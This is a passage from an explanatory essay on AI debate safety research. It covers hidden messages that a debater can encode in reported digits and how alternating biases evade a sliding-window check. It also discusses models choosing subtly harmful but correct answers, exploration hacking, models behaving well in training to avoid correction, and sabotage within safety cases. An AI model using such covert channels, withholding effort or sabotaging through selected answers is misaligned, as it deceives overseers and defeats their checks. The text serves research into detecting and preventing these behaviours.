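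A human judge wouldn't know the true probabilities and so would learn less. But another copy of Alice might know them and could read a message that the judge can't see.

An objection from Bob can make the leak worse, because the judge sees the exact number Bob disputes. If Alice bases her estimate on 1,000 samples, it has three decimal places, such as 0.750. With a Δ of 0.0001, she reports 0.7501 or 0.7499, and the last digit reveals Q. Rounding would hide that digit. Holland and colleagues list less precise reports as one possible defence, but they haven't analysed the effects.

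### What the sliding window catches

The defence they do analyse lets Bob object to either a single step or a run of W steps. For a run, the judge estimates the true probability at each step and averages Alice's errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Random errors mostly cancel, but a constant bias doesn't. The check detects a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more, where d is 150 for a program with a K of 1. Alice wins at most one debate in 150 if she has such a bias, but still wins at least three in five if she is unbiased and her claim is true.

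A window of 10,000 steps lowers the bias that Alice can introduce undetected from 1/2,400 to 1/15,000, which reduces the information per step about 39-fold. But the judge needs about 60 million human answers for each step in the window, or roughly 600 billion in total, which is more than anyone could collect.

Alice can also avoid the check by adding Δ on odd steps and subtracting it on even steps when Q is true, and doing the opposite when Q is false. Her average error is then close to zero, but anyone who knows the pattern learns as much as before. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make the record confidential.

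The window also doesn't help when Alice can choose between correct answers. Suppose she has to name one flawed trial, and some university trials and some company trials are flawed. Either kind is a correct answer, so she can reveal a full bit in a single answer by choosing according to Q. The tiny biases in the theorem reveal information much more slowly, so the bridge example is probably closer to the real danger.

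### Choosing among acceptable answers

Pfau and Irving consider in *Unexploitable search* (2025) what an AI system could achieve by making such choices over many questions. Their example is a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model systematically fails to mention problems the researchers have overlooked. A coding model could similarly write correct programs that make later attacks easier.

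One commenter objected that the model in the first example is simply underperforming. They argued that if the researchers would recognise the overlooked problem once it was pointed out, advice that mentioned it should earn a higher reward. The reply was that an explanation people can recognise may be hard to find, and that the harm may lie in a long series of choices that reviewers see only one at a time.

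Pfau and Irving want the model to choose at random among equally good answers, and propose a game to make it do so:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the rule, gives her answer.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

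If Alice favours a particular kind of answer, Bob can pick a rule against it. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to give every high-scoring answer the same probability. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it that scores about as well, which would make at least half her answers harmless. A plot that needs 20 harmful answers in a row, each chosen independently, would then succeed at most about once in a million attempts.

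Rewarding randomness directly would be simpler, but a model can earn that reward by varying the variable names in its code. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe, since no short prompt can specify an arbitrary renaming.

The guarantee is too weak where one harmful answer is enough to do the damage. The same commenter argued that the game might even make a harmless Alice worse, because Bob could label harmless answers "evil" and Alice would then have to give harmful ones part of the time to avoid losing. The reply was that most of Bob's rules would have nothing to do with safety, and that harmful goals are hard to satisfy at the same time without lowering the visible score. One concession in the reply was that preventing every harmful answer would take a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden vulnerabilities in code.

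The commenter preferred training the model to stay close to what a careful person would write. That would discourage choices that look strange to people, but it may also limit the model to human ability. *Unexploitable search* reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether either method works better. A test proposed in the comments was to train a model to write vulnerable code and see whether the game brings the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal.

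### What an average guarantee allows

The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate limits the share of wrong answers to 5ε. With ε = 0.01, that allows up to 50,000 wrong answers in a million. An earlier version gave a bound of 4ε, or 40,000 in a million, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since reported an error in that version's main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability.

The theorem doesn't limit which answers can be wrong. If 3 per cent of the questions concern drug doses, the model could get every one of them wrong and stay within the bound. The bound also applies only to the mix of questions for which it was proved. If hospitals use the model mainly for drug doses, most of its answers could be wrong.

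Even this bound requires the honest arguments to be stable on nearly every question. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the corrected theorem allows stability to fail on at most 0.01/4⁴ of the questions, or 39 in a million. The same limit applies to questions where Alice can't answer the subclaims. To guarantee at most 50,000 wrong answers on a million questions, developers would need stable arguments for at least 999,961 of them.

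Making ε smaller sharply raises the bound on Bob's size. A developer who wanted a 95 per cent chance that all million answers are right, whatever the pattern of errors, would need an error rate of at most 1 in 20 million. That requires ε = 10^−8, a million times smaller than before. Because the bound grows with 1/ε², it would be a trillion times larger.

A 5 per cent error rate may be acceptable for a search engine, but it isn't for a system that could do serious harm with one wrong answer. Li and colleagues' sampling protocol gives a guarantee for each question separately, but only for stable arguments. Even a right answer can still come with a hidden message.

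### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a developer's argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, makes one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, then returns a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, and they use the paper only if it passes several debates about whether its claims are true.

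The argument has four main claims. Here ε is the error rate the developer can accept in use, and ε′ is a lower rate reached in training.

| Claim | What it mainly depends on | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game close to optimally | Training and exploration | How to show that the system isn't avoiding good strategies |
| 2. A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | Verifying steps | Stability, shifting definitions and errors in human judgement |
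| 3. The error rate stays below ε while the system is in use | Training that continues after deployment | What to do when there is no time to correct a mistake |
| 4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate | How and where the developer uses the system | How many bad actions sabotage takes, and whether separate runs can coordinate |

Only the second claim depends mainly on verifying steps. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path. To support the claim, a developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process is usually right. The process could often be wrong because judges are biased, or because experts know some truths only from experience and can't argue for them step by step. Buhl and colleagues leave blank the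 space for evidence that small errors won't change the result.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. Suppose Bob could refute Alice's argument about trial 212 but never tries. The argument passes, and Bob's training gives him no reason to change. Developers could train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and see whether her reward falls. If it hardly falls, Alice probably wasn't holding back. This test isn't conclusive, because Bob might hold back in the extra training too. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

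The third claim matters because a model may behave differently once people start to use it, either because the questions change or because it behaved well in training only to avoid correction. The proposed remedy is to keep holding debates about the model's answers and actions, and to retrain it regularly. This can limit the damage only if the model can't do much harm before the next retraining.

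For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 5 per cent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 100 bad actions. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a billion will contain that many. But the average would also be 5 per cent if half the runs contained 100 bad actions and the other half contained none. So to support the claim, a developer has to limit errors within each run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, but their calculation still needs a reliable estimate of how errors are distributed.

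Debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims may also miss statements that are true but misleading. Buhl and colleagues have the debaters argue about each action that produced the paper as well, which helps somewhat. They hope that work on unexploitable search will help with errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a broader criticism from safety engineering that AI safety cases usually justify a finished system, when they should guide decisions from the start of development until the system is retired. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of how engineers designed them, and tests are only part of the evidence. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism because its central evidence is about how developers train the system. But it starts from an existing model, so it barely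 covers earlier decisions.

Buhl and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only uses in which a few mistakes can't cause great harm. When a single action could be disastrous, the fourth claim is false by definition, and retraining comes too late to support the third. They suggest having the model propose many actions and holding debates about them before it carries one out. They say this might repair the third claim but wouldn't fully repair the fourth.
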